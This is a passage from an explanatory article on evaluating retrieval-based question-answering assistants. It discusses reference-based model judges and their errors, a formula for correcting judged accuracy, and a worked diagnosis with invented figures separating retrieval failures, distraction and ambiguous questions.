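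*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that model judges that compare answers with a reference also give low scores to correct answers missing from it, and that averaging several judges doesn't remove an error they share. Without any reference, judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. Listing every valid answer is therefore as important for a model judge as for string matching.

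Even a complete list may not be enough, because the judge model can ignore it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that when the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training, the judge tends to follow its training. This matters most for collections whose facts have changed since the judge was trained.

The human labels used to check a judge should come from people with the relevant expertise. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from experts and crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

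A builder can grade a sample from each run by hand and use it to correct the judge's scores. If the judge accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

corrected accuracy = (judged accuracy − f) ÷ (t − f).

In the legal test, t = 85% and f = 3.2%. If that judge scored a new run at 50%, the corrected accuracy would be about 57%. Because t and f can differ between runs, each run needs its own sample. Von Däniken and colleagues build a similar correction into a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of the result.

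### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a company tests an assistant that answers questions from its internal documents. The test has 300 clear questions, and the assistant retrieves ten passages for each. The figures in this example are invented.

| Run | Right answers | Change from the run above |
|---|---|---|
| A. Closed-book | 32% | – |
| B. Evidence only | 91% | +59 |
| C. Evidence and neutral text | 90% | −1 |
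| D. Evidence and distractors | 84% | −6 |
| E. Full pipeline | 63% | −21 |

The model needs the documents, and it uses them well when it gets the right ones. The one-point loss from length is only three questions and could be chance. Failed retrieval lowers the score far more than anything else.

Distraction matters even less in the full pipeline than in runs C and D. Those runs always include the evidence, but the full pipeline has it among its ten passages for only 70% of questions. If those questions are typical, distraction lowers the pipeline's score by about 0.70 × 6, or 4.2 points, and removing every distractor would gain no more than that.

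The next step is to check where the missing evidence ranks. Suppose the top 50 passages contain the evidence for 88% of questions. The first fix to try is retrieving 50 passages and using a reranker to choose the best ten. The pipeline's overall accuracy of 63% implies that it answers 84% of questions correctly when the evidence is present and 14% when it is missing. If reranking raised recall in the final ten from 70% to 82%, accuracy would rise to 0.82 × 84 + 0.18 × 14, or about 71%. If the top 50 had contained the evidence for only 72% of questions, reranking could have raised recall by at most two points, and it would make more sense to check how the documents are split or try adding keyword search.

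The company also tests 100 ambiguous questions, once with the full pipeline and once with evidence for every reading in the prompt.

| Response | Full pipeline | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, each with its condition | 10 | 16 |
| One correct answer, reading stated | 18 | 17 |
| One correct answer, reading not stated | 50 | 43 |
| Answers merged | 12 | 17 |
| Wrong or refused | 10 | 7 |

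In the full pipeline, 68 responses give one correct answer. If each question had two equally likely readings but only one reference answer, a grader would mark about 34 of these responses right and 34 wrong, although the system did the same thing in both cases.

Supplying all the evidence adds only six complete answers and produces more merged ones, so the reranker that helps with clear questions would do little for ambiguous ones. The company should first try instructing the system to list the conditions that separate the possible answers before it answers. The company should then rerun the clear questions to check whether the instruction makes the system find several readings where there is only one.
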